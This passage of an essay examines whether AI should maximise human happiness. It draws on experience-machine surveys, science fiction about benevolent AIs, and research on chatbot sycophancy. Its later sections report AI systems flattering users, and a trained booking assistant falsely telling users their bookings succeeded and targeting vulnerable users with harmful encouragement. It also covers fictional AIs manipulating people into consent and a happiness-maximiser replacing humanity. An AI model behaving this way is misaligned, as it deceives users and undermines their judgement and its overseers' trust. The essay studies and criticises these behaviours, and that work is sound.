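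This picture is attractive, but it concedes a lot. If Yarrow's life is better than a contented colonist's despite containing less pleasure, then pleasure is not the only good, and the defender has joined the third view. If her life is better because its pleasures are of a higher kind, Concordia needs to know how much lower pleasure would make up for losing them. Mill's method was to ask people who had known both kinds. Concordia can't use it, because the colonists have known only one kind of life and would judge with preferences Concordia gave them.

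*Friendship Is Optimal* gives defenders better evidence. In *MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, Gwern wrote that readers were evenly split over whether the novella's world was a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, though this was an impression, not a count. A typical reaction, according to Gwern, was "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today".

Life in Equestria lacks several of the usual defects, since the ponies know that they have moved and their friends have minds. Readers probably disagree about it in large part because they compare it with different lives. Celest-A.I. offers a large improvement to someone with constant pain and few friends, but someone who compares Equestria with the best possible human life may find it a poor substitute. Defenders can fairly reply that hardly anyone has such a life to give up.

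### The experience machine

James Gunn's novel *The Joy Makers* (1961), which he put together from stories of the mid-1950s, begins with a company that sells happiness as a science called hedonics. Hedonics later takes over society. By the last part, a machine is in charge of everyone's happiness, and a visitor from Venus finds the people of Earth lying in womb-like cells filled with fluid, dreaming whatever pleases them.

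Thirteen years later the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, based an argument on a similar scenario. He imagined scientists who could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a brilliant novel or getting to know a new friend, by sending signals into your brain through electrodes. Your body would spend the whole time in a tank. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Inside, you don't know that you are in a machine. Everybody else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

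The argument runs as follows:

1. If only the way a life feels from the inside matters to how well it goes, no life could be better than one in the machine.
2. Most of us would nevertheless refuse to plug in for life.
3. So something matters to us besides the way our lives feel.

Nozick suggested that we want to write the novel, not just to have the experience of writing it. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had been in the tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many people want contact with something deeper.

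He then imagined other machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you want to be, but he thought nobody would use it and then happily get into the tank. A result machine brings about in the real world whatever you would have achieved by your own efforts. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines live our lives for us. A benevolent superintelligence is much like his result machine, and Williamson's Gay makes a similar complaint about the humanoids who taught her the violin.

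In a later version, from 1989, Nozick described a parent who is proud of artworks that critics only pretend to admire, and whose children seem loving but secretly detest them. Few of us would want our children to live this way, however pleasant it felt. To address the loneliness of the tank, he also imagined one machine giving everyone matching parts of the same illusion. He thought this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

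The argument threatens hedonism and every other theory on which only states of mind matter. A desire-satisfaction theorist can say that the machine is bad for people who want a real life, but must admit that it is good for anyone who truly wants to go in. For decades philosophers treated the argument as decisive, and some still rely on it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for example, uses it to argue against hedonism.

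People's refusal to enter the experience machine does not prove that reality is worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people may care about something that has no value in itself, as many do about wealth. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse because they recognize that reality is worth having. Defenders of the happy world therefore need a better explanation of the refusal.

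### Starting inside the machine

Defenders of this view mainly argue that people who refuse to enter the machine are clinging to the life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If this bias explains the refusals, people who start inside the machine should be just as reluctant to leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this on 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version of a story. In the story, a stranger comes to your door, explains that you have by mistake spent your whole life so far in an experience machine, and offers to unplug you. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, one group learned nothing about their real lives, another learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

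This reversal only replaces the bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine, which is now the familiar option. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, looked for a more neutral case. He asked first-year marketing and philosophy students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave online workers a similar story in which the two lives would be equally happy.

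The following year, Weijers went back to asking people about themselves (*Experience Machine Experiments*, workshop slides, 2018). His participants were American online workers, some of whom read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Study | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's own case | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
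| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, machine far more enjoyable | about 80 | 45% |
| Rowland | For Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | For oneself, family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that refusing Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value contact with reality. Half of his Monaco group chose to stay in the machine even when reality came with a fortune, but the other half chose to give up everything they had known to live in reality. The groups were also so small that one answer changed a result by four percentage points. When De Brigard told people that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith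 put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

Status quo bias explains only part of the 40-point difference between Nozick's case and the case of Boris, however. In his later slides, Weijers attributed 16 points to clearing away distractions in the wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

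### Pleasure and something else

Rowland's result is the most awkward one for hedonists. If only pleasure counts, two equally happy lives are equally good. Yet 73 of 81 people chose the real life for Boris.

Rowland thinks many people value reality but value pleasure more, which would explain the other results too. Suppose living in reality adds 3 points to the value of Boris's life, and his pleasure adds the rest. If the machine offers 10 points of pleasure and reality only 4, life in the machine is better, by 10 to 7. If both offer 10, real life is better, by 13 to 10. The same person could therefore consistently choose the machine in Weijers's experiment and reality in Rowland's. De Brigard's students also fit this pattern, since far more of them would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

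The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. It is a flaw, but Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Of the 73 who chose reality, only one said that it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. People can invent reasons after a forced choice, so the experiment is worth repeating with a third option. Even without that option, convinced hedonists should have split roughly evenly between the two lives, and Rowland's participants didn't come close to that.

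Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have another answer to comparisons of this kind. A real life usually does other people some good and an imaginary one doesn't, so we may admire the real life morally and mistake this for a judgement about how well it goes for the person living it. Rowland told people to ignore effects on others, but they may not have managed to. When Weijers gave similar instructions, some of his students still wrote that they had responsibilities to others.

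Those responsibilities complicate the hedonists' explanation too. Smith had objected that unplugging would separate De Brigard's students from everyone they knew, and a person who won't leave her children is hardly showing an irrational preference for the familiar. In Weijers's 2018 survey, the proportion who chose reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent once family and friends had gone. Perhaps many people choose reality for the particular people in it. If so, that doesn't help the hedonists, because the machine would have supplied imitations that felt better than the originals. But a hedonist can also say that the real world had become lonelier and less pleasant, and the survey results fit both explanations.

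Weijers also found that people who felt depressed or were interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in. He acknowledged that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the finding is little more than a lead for later research.

In a 2018 experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of people accepted a standard experience machine, while 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences without a tank. Part of the horror in Gunn and Nozick may therefore come from the fluid and the electrodes. But someone who takes the pill keeps her own house and friends, and only her feelings change. The pill is closer to the humanoids' euphoride than to a private world, so people who accept it haven't said they would give up reality.

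Philosophers have sometimes dismissed such surveys, arguing that trained people give better answers. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found little support for this. Philosophers gave only slightly more consistent answers than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of non-philosophers had misread or resisted some part of it.

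De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals by status quo bias and fear of risk, and adds that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning there. They do, but they know they are in a virtual world, they meet other real people, and they can log off. Evidence from other cultures is thin, and some of it concerns a different question. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* describes an international survey, mostly of students, in which wanting as much happiness as possible was more common in some cultures than in others. That should worry anyone who plans to maximise happiness for the whole planet, but the survey didn't measure how many people would enter the tank.

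### What the percentages are worth

Surveys can't show whether hedonism is true, because the majority could be mistaken whether 90 per cent prefer reality or 68 per cent prefer the machine. They matter because Nozick's argument, which Weijers found 28 scholars had treated as a knockdown argument, begins from a claim about what people would choose. In its simple form, that nearly everyone refuses the machine, the claim is false. The weaker claim that most people think reality counts for something when pleasure is equal holds up fairly well.

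A machine that held the desire-satisfaction view would learn more from the surveys. It would find that people want different things and that their answers depend heavily on the details of the offer. It should then describe the offer honestly and let each person decide. Even if every participant had accepted, the machine would not have had permission to plug in anyone it hadn't asked. The participants were also answering a hypothetical question, and might have chosen differently if the offer had been real.

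### Something to do

Defenders who think reality matters can reject the tank and still want the AI to look after people in the real world. Those people would face a different difficulty, because the AI would do everything better than they could. Bostrom discusses this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), published ten years after *Superintelligence*. He supposes that the dangers have passed and that technology can do nearly everything the laws of physics allow.

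Bostrom thinks losing our jobs would be the easy part, since we could fill the time with hobbies and children. The harder problem is that nearly everything we do is partly a means to something else, which a machine could supply directly. There is no need to exercise if a drug keeps you fit, and no point in shopping if a machine knows your taste better than you do. Even looking after a child becomes hard to justify if a robot does it better.

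Bostrom offers several defences against emptiness. People could feel wonderful, and he warns against treating this as trivial. Their experiences could be rich as well as pleasant if they gave their attention to beauty or great ideas. They could do things for the sake of doing them, and adopt artificial purposes, as players of games already do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that carried it there would not help her. People's ties to one another and to their traditions could also give them reasons to do things themselves. For example, if the widow in the first section had promised her husband that she would look after his roses herself, a robot could not keep that promise for her.

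These are good answers, and they deal with much of what Caroline disliked about Cyberspace. The case of the promise is particularly strong, because the promise gives someone a purpose that she didn't make up to pass the time. But strict hedonists can't fully rely on this case. On their view, the widow's work in the garden is worth only the pleasure it brings, and if a false memory of gardening would please her more, she should have the memory instead.

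### Machines with more than one aim

Iain M. Banks wrote the best-known favourable portrait of life under superintelligent machines. In his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, human beings live for centuries in great comfort while vast AIs called Minds run their ships and artificial worlds. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his world whether it could write music as good as his. It could, and he wonders why he should bother composing. The conversation turns to people who spend days climbing a mountain when an aircraft could put them on the summit. The comparison suggests a reason to keep making music, and it might have helped Williamson's Gay, who gave up the violin.

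Making people happy is only one of the Minds' interests. They also explore imaginary universes for fun, and some of them are vain or eccentric. They could probably make their citizens happier by reading everyone's thoughts, but they consider it disgraceful to do so without permission. So many readers would like to live in their society perhaps because the Minds care about more than happiness.

Banks wrote in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) that his utopia, the Culture, could satisfy every desire from within itself except the desire not to feel useless. Its citizens satisfy that desire by interfering in less fortunate civilisations, usually with good intentions. Their sense of purpose therefore depends on other people's misery, and they would need to find purpose elsewhere if the Minds ever solved the rest of the galaxy's problems.

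In Jamie Wahls's short story *Utopia, LOL?* (*Strange Horizons*, 2017), a man called Charlie has a similar need. He wakes from a freezer in a future where trillions of people live as software in universes they chose. An AI called Allocator must ensure "the safety and flourishing of intelligent life". Its cautious makers forbade it to infer consent, so when Charlie says "I suppose so" and then "Yeah", it waits for a plain yes. His guide, Kit, is scatterbrained and enthusiastic, and likes to spend her time as a bird or a floor tile.

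Charlie chooses a world modelled on Tolkien's Middle-earth and lives for ten years among perfect elves, but finds them boring. He tells Kit that he wants to benefit other people, and Allocator already has a way for him to do so. Humanity is running out of matter to turn into computers, and Allocator's makers forbade it to extend its influence beyond the solar system, so it needs volunteers to pilot probes to other stars. Each would travel alone, with a one in five chance of never coming back.

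Kit works out that Allocator planned all of this, including the boredom. When Charlie looks to Allocator for an answer, it admits that it did, and he consents anyway. After he has gone, Kit sees that the hangar is nearly empty. She has guided many others before him and agreed each time to have her memories sealed. She agrees again.

Allocator manipulates Charlie about as thoroughly as Celest-A.I. manipulates Lars. The story still portrays it warmly, partly because Allocator tells the truth when it matters and says it feels regret. Its second aim also makes a practical difference, because Allocator has to weigh safety against flourishing. It can therefore let Charlie do something really dangerous and really useful, whereas Prime Intellect could offer Caroline only imitation danger.

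More than one aim is some protection, then, but less than it looks. If a machine gives each aim a fixed weight, it still ranks outcomes by a single number. For Allocator this might be

$$U = aS + bF,$$

where *S* is safety, *F* is flourishing, and *a* and *b* are the weights. Like the happiness machine in the first section, it will sacrifice anything that appears in neither term. Most of the Earth has already gone to make computers, and Kit looks in vain for an elephant on the one island that is left.

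The rules about consent are different because Allocator can't trade them away. They explain why it waits patiently for Charlie to say "yes", but it also gets round them by arranging his life so that he will say it. Banks's Minds seldom need such rules, since their good behaviour comes mostly from their decent characters. Banks shows a world that many people would be glad to live in, but he doesn't explain how anyone could write a goal that would produce it.

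### Matter arranged for bliss

A defender who wants to avoid such lists can go back to pleasure alone. The hardest case for this position concerns people who are already very happy. Even a happy person produces pleasure inefficiently, because much of her brain is occupied with other tasks, such as balance and memory, and she sleeps for a third of her life. A machine designed to maximize pleasure would produce more of it by taking her apart and building something that only feels pleasure. Writers on AI call this imagined substance hedonium.

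The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that this brings utilitarianism close to the paperclip maximiser. A sufficiently powerful utilitarian would have the same reason to kill everybody as the paperclip maximiser, because our bodies contain matter that it could use for something better. This is true whatever it would make from the matter, so a machine that filled the universe with the best possible pattern of beauty or fun would also have to remove us.

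Suppose that the matter needed to support one blissful citizen could produce a thousand times as much pleasure if it were turned into hedonium. A machine that maximises total pleasure would then have to replace Gunn's dreamers, Iceman's ponies and the whole population of the Culture. It would be understanding its goal correctly, which the smile-maximiser arguably does not. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion and say that we resist it out of loyalty to our own kind. They may add that our descendants will replace us anyway, and that few of us regard that as a catastrophe.

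Most defenders will want to resist, and they have some room to do so because hedonism is only a theory of well-being. It doesn't say that anyone should create as much pleasure as possible. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A machine built on that principle would try to make each existing person as happy as it could, but would have no reason to fill the galaxy with new pleasure.

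Such a machine might still gradually reach much the same outcome. It could offer Aurora a small operation that removes her memory of a quarrel and leaves her slightly happier. Then it could remove her interest in politics, which mostly upsets her, and later her ability to be bored. Each change would raise her pleasure, until the being left in her bed felt only bliss. If that being is still Aurora, a hedonist has to call this the best year of her life. If she died somewhere along the way, the machine should have stopped before then, but hedonism has no criterion for when that happened.

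A more cautious defender can point out that nobody knows which arrangements of matter feel anything, so a machine that converted everyone might produce a universe with no pleasure in it. This is a very good reason to wait, but it would no longer apply if the machine settled the question, which a superintelligence might do.

Few people seem to want this outcome when they hear it described plainly. Inglis argued in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (2021) that experience machines are a poor test of hedonism because they offer so much besides pleasure, including the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. Inglis proposed a machine that gives everyone only pleasure, and found that people widely rejected it. Many of those who would enter Nozick's tank or emigrate to Equestria are probably attracted by the adventures and the company, and would not want to become hedonium.

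Carlsmith himself answers that a decent agent gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. He imagines neighbours who are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money on paperclips. Most of us would think this odd and leave them alone. He thinks people are entitled to a space of their own in which nobody improves them by force, though he doesn't think preferences are all that matters, since some people's preferences are cruel. He also describes Jim, who spends his evenings drunk in front of bad television when he would enjoy Mozart more. A machine that took Carlsmith's advice might recommend a concert, but if Jim said no, it would let him watch television, even though this would mean slightly less pleasure in the universe.

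## Fifth view: real AI does not have one fixed goal

Prime Intellect, Celest-A.I. and the humanoids each pursue a goal that their makers wrote down, but nobody has written such a goal into ChatGPT or Claude. Sceptics conclude that the stories describe machines that nobody is building.

Iceman, who invented Celest-A.I., is one of these sceptics. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), posted on the eleventh anniversary of his novella, he called the novella a product of its time and said it "did not predict how things have turned out". He recalled that a decade earlier, people expected AI to reason in symbols and maximise a utility function. They thought somebody would write a program that improved its own source code, and would probably get the utility function wrong because human values are complex and fragile. In the novella, Hanna makes this kind of mistake with the word "human".

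The sceptics are largely right about how today's systems work. But companies train those systems partly on whether people like their answers, which creates a milder form of the same problem even though nobody chose happiness as the goal.

### Habits instead of a goal

Bostrom imagined people giving a superintelligent programmer a formal test of success, which it would pass in a way they never intended. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* replies that people now describe the program they want in ordinary English, and a model like Claude is good at working out what they mean. The essay concludes that this rules out one of Bostrom's catastrophes, at least for language models. But Bostrom had already accepted that a machine might understand us and still pursue something else, so sceptics also need an argument about the machine's motives.

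The AI safety researcher Alex Turner offered one in 2022, using an example very close to Hibbard's proposal. In it, you watch a robot through a webcam while it learns, and press a button that reinforces its behaviour whenever it makes you smile. The usual prediction is that once the robot is highly intelligent, it will seize the button or paralyse your face into a smile. Turner thought both answers assume, without proving it, that the training would leave the robot caring about buttons or smiles.

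His reason is that each press of the button strengthens whatever calculations led to what the robot just did. If the robot tells a joke and you smile and press, it becomes more likely to tell jokes when people are near. The training cannot strengthen a plan to paralyse your face if the robot has never tried one. After thousands of presses, Turner expected the robot to have a large collection of tendencies, each triggered by certain situations. Similarly, a waiter whose tips go up when he remembers names may end up with a good memory for names, or a real fondness for his regulars. It doesn't follow that he wants tips above everything else, or that he would steal from his customers to get them.

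Turner thought something would probably go wrong with this robot, though he couldn't say exactly what. He suspected that many of the possible outcomes were bad but not horrible. He was about 80 per cent confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, on reflection, cares only about a familiar quantity such as the number of happy people.

Other researchers disagreed. Some argued that training favours compact solutions, and that one general problem-solver with a simple goal takes up less room in a network than thousands of separate habits. Others expected the habits to merge into larger goals as the system became more intelligent. Turner replied that human beings, the only general intelligence available for study, don't spend every moment looking for the best way to achieve one simple aim. This seems reasonable, although evolution and commercial training differ too much for the comparison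 to settle much.

The answer also depends on the type of training. Turner later restricted his argument to algorithms that adjust a system's behaviour after the fact, without a model of the world to plan with. A machine that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the highest does aim at reward. One critic thought that any AI worth worrying about would work this way. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes Turner's claim that reward works by "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", and restates it more cautiously as the claim that current methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward. That is hard to dispute, but it allows that they sometimes might. The title adds that the people building the model are trying to get a high score even if the model isn't.

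### From text to a chatbot

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and people's approval affects only the later ones. In the first stage, the model predicts the next word in passages from an enormous quantity of text, and software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a doctor's advice to a flatterer's letter. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this stage as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant.

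OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later training. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which various reward signals score the model's answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

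The score often comes from a second model, called a reward model, because nobody could read everything the chatbot writes during training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people would choose. Developers also use language models to grade answers against a written rubric. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, says that these processes instil behavioural tendencies similar to preferences, but denies that the models want anything. Such tendencies are enough to cause trouble even if the models want nothing.

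A tendency to please can arise wherever approval affects an AI's score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, tested five AI assistants. When users questioned correct answers, the assistants frequently admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. They also repeated users' errors and gave predictably slanted feedback. Sharma and colleagues thought the raters were part of the cause, because they sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a mistaken belief to one that corrected it.

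Newer work suggests that raters are less to blame than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone is sycophantic only if the person is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. The team, based at Meta, used an automated grader to score how much answers agreed with the user in three public collections of human ratings. The grader matched human judgements on about 92 per cent of test items. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

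| Collection of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The raters' preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. It also varied with how researchers collected the ratings. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users comparing two models. Community Alignment recruits people in five countries to study diverse values, which may encourage them to think harder about what makes a good answer.

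Even a weak preference can have a strong effect once a model trains on it. In HH-RLHF, leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about six times in ten. Suppose this reflects a pure liking for agreement, and that the model starts out equally likely to flatter or to correct. In a standard idealisation of this training, the odds of flattery become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{k},$$

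where *k* is larger the harder the training pushes the model towards high scores. If *k* is 1, the model flatters 60 per cent of the time, just as the raters would choose. If *k* is 2, it flatters 69 per cent of the time, and if *k* is 10, about 98 per cent. No rater wanted a chatbot that nearly always flatters, but a reward model that slightly favours flattery will produce one if nothing else pushes back.

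Real training includes other signals that counteract this effect, so this calculation shows only what could happen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that the evidence for such amplification is mostly observational and often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more direct test using automated judges. They chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model under rubrics that either stressed each value or played it down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher under the rubrics that stressed it. The effect was modest, the test used only one small model, and values chosen at random moved the result in both directions. Still, it shows that asking for a value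 such as empathy can increase flattery even when nobody asks for flattery.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

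According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company had only their impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the update. By Sunday it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began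 restoring the old version, which took about a day.

This episode is the closest real counterpart to Bostrom's story of the delighted sponsor, and it is an example of Goodhart's law. A thumbs-up usually means an answer was good, so adding the signal was sensible. Once it carried more weight in training, the model gave more answers that earn a thumbs-up, whether or not they are good. But the episode ended very differently from Bostrom's story, because people outside the company complained and OpenAI replaced the model within days, with no resistance from the model.

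OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the buttons, from memory, or from the rest of the update.

### A lying robot and a booking assistant

Asimov described a machine with this weakness in "Liar!", published in 1941. An unexplained manufacturing fault lets a robot called Herbie read minds. Susan Calvin, who defends the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. It also tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and named Bogert as his successor. In fact, the colleague is about to marry someone else, and the director has no plans to leave.

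Calvin works out that Herbie tells people what they hope to hear because it has to obey the First Law and can read minds, so it knows that disappointment hurts them. She takes her revenge by pointing out that the men want to know what went wrong in Herbie's manufacture. Explaining will hurt their pride, since a machine will have solved what they could not, but keeping quiet will hurt them by withholding the answer. She repeats this until Herbie breaks down.

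Herbie's lies make people happy only until they discover the truth. Herbie can read minds and might have foreseen this, but seems to apply the First Law only to immediate pain, ignoring the greater pain to come. Training an AI on immediate approval similarly ignores the harm its answers may do later.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model that behaved very much like Herbie. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users could not see whether the booking had gone through, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell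 them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a second setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only a small share of users reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the harmful ones.

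One attempted fix, mixing ordinary safety training into the process, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

These experiments show what a model can learn from user approval, but not how often this happens in products. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable ones to be gullible. They also admit that another of their settings, in which the model nudged undecided users towards harmful choices, was unrealistic. Commercial developers combine user approval with many other signals, as OpenAI did even in April 2025. The booking assistant is the most convincing case because anyone, not only a gullible user, might thank an assistant for a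 booking they can't check.

Kindness can compete with accuracy even when nobody trains a model on approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Using cognitive models to reveal value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an account of human speech in which a speaker weighs competing values, such as being informative and being kind. They found that the choice of base model and its original training text had more lasting effects on this balance than the choice of feedback data. So some of a chatbot's tact probably comes from the human writing it was trained on.

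That approach describes a model as if it were maximising a weighted sum, which resembles a utility function. One can describe almost any consistent behaviour this way, including the waiter's. The description summarises what the model tends to say, without showing that the model searches for whatever would raise the sum, as Celest-A.I. does.

### What flattering answers do to people

Herbie's listeners soon found out that it had lied to them, but people who get flattering advice from a chatbot may never realise they were misled. They may also behave worse towards others as a result. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this.

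They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The team used only posts where the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of these cases. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) gives the example of someone who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

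News reports repeated the finding that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figures in the article suggest this means 49 percentage points, which is a much larger difference. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the chart shows the models 48 points higher, at about 87 per cent. A rate only 48 per cent higher than people's would have been about 58 per cent.

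Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship.

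| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering answers higher, trusted the flattering AI more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

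The main weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compared the flattering chatbot with one that always disapproved, not a neutral one, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people humbler. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use. The team also measured what people said they would do about a conflict, but didn't check whether they did it.

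In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, the flattered group was less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as their friends and family. But they spent no less time with others, and became neither humbler nor noticeably more conceited.

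People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives. In the flattered group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. A friend who sometimes gets tired or takes the other side in a quarrel may seem worse next to a chatbot that never does. Béchard's machine has to separate people to give them ideal companions, but this experiment suggests that ideal companions could make real ones less satisfying even when people stay together. The effect was small, however, and the measure of satisfaction was exploratory, so the experiment needs repeating.

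In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. A machine that followed the desire-satisfaction view would have to give most of these people the flattering chatbot, unless it also counted their wish to be good friends.

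The evidence about loneliness is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conditions of chatbot use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but the trial cannot show that heavy use makes people lonely, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

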